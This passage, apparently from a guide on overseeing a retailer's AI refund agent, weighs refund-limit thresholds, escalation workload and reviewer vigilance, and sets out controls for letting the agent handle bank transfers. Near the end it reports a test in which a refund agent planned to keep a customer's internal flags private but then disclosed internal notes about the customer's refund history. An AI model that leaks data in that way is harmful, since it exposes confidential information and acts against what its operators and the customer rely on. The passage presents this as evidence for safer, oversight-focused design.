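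Suppose a manager wants more human control and lowers the limit from £100 to £60, which doubles escalations.

| Per month | Limit of £100 | Limit of £60 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated requests | 800 (8%) | 1,600 (16%) |
| Staff time at six minutes each | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| Refunds paid without review | 9,200 | 8,400 |
| Upper limit on wrong refunds without review | 46 | 46 |
| Bad requests among those escalated | 80 (10%) | About 84 (5%) |

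About 52 of the supervisor's 600 tests were of refunds that now go to staff. The other 548 support an upper limit of 0.55% on the error rate, which is again at most 46 wrong refunds, now out of the remaining 8,400. The 0.5% limit would give 42, but it depends on all 600 tests. Lowering the refund limit may have prevented some errors, but the existing tests can't show that it did.

If errors are spread evenly at 0.5%, the extra 800 escalations contain about four wrong refunds. Advisers who catch 60% would stop two or three of them, saving around £190 for 80 hours of work. The case for the lower limit would be stronger if false claims clustered just below £100. The supervisor could find this out by checking more refunds between £60 and £100.

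The advisers may also become less attentive. If the retailer doesn't hire anyone, they will have three minutes for each request instead of six. Bad requests will be rarer, at 5% of the total instead of 10%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30–40%, and professionals show a similar pattern. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most of these misses to people mentally disengaging from the task.

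Deciding on refunds is different from searching an image, and in many of these experiments targets were much rarer than bad requests would be after the retailer's change. But even a small effect would matter, because a rise in the advisers' miss rate from 40% to 43% would cancel out the benefit of the lower limit.

One remedy in this research is a short practice session with frequent targets and immediate feedback on each answer, which keeps people more alert when targets become rare again. The retailer could begin each shift with ten practice claims, five of them false. Feedback on every ordinary decision could make advisers less alert, because it would keep reminding them how rarely anything is wrong.

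The retailer could also consider a higher limit. A six-minute review costs about £2, so with a 60% catch rate and a 0.5% error rate, the break-even formula gives a limit of about £670. But the supervisor tested only refunds up to £100, and larger ones probably attract more fraud, so she should test some before the retailer raises the limit.

### If the agent gains access to bank details

When a refund is due and the customer's card no longer works, an adviser asks for the customer's bank details and sends a transfer. This happens about 200 times a month. If the retailer gave the agent access to these bank details so that it could make the transfers itself, all five entries would need to change.

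| Entry | What is now wrong or missing | Replacement or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria | The agent no longer pays only the original card | "It makes transfers only to an account that the customer has confirmed. It never displays or changes an account number." |
| Escalation and halting | No rule covers a changed account | "A person decides every transfer to a new or changed account, whatever the amount." |
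| Human oversight | Advisers can't tell who supplied the account number | "Before approving a changed account, an adviser calls the phone number on the original order." |
| Risk class | The agent now reads bank numbers and can pay a stranger | "Class 3 of 3. A person approves every transfer until we have tested 600 without an error." |
| Incident handling | No severity level covers exposed bank details | "Any exposure of bank details is Level 3, even if nobody loses money." |

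The retailer can keep the £100 limit for card refunds and the 0.5% result, but it must state that the result covers only card refunds. At 200 transfers a month, 600 tests will take three months. Until then, the advisers' workload will hardly change, because they already handle these transfers.

The statement that the agent can read bank details should be public, since customers bear much of the risk. UK data-protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organisation would almost certainly have to report a leak of bank details.

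Telling the agent to keep the details private would not be enough. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent wrote in its planning that it shouldn't reveal a customer's internal flags, but in its next message it told the customer about internal notes with concerns about their past refund behaviour.

A safer design would hide the account numbers from the agent. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. The agent works only with reference codes for employees, while separate secure hardware holds the bank details and blocks any payment outside the human resources director's limits. The refund agent could likewise request a transfer to "the account on file for this customer" without seeing the number. It couldn't leak bank details, but it could still pay the wrong customer. The retailer would therefore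 still need the new rules on changed accounts and the separate tests of transfers.
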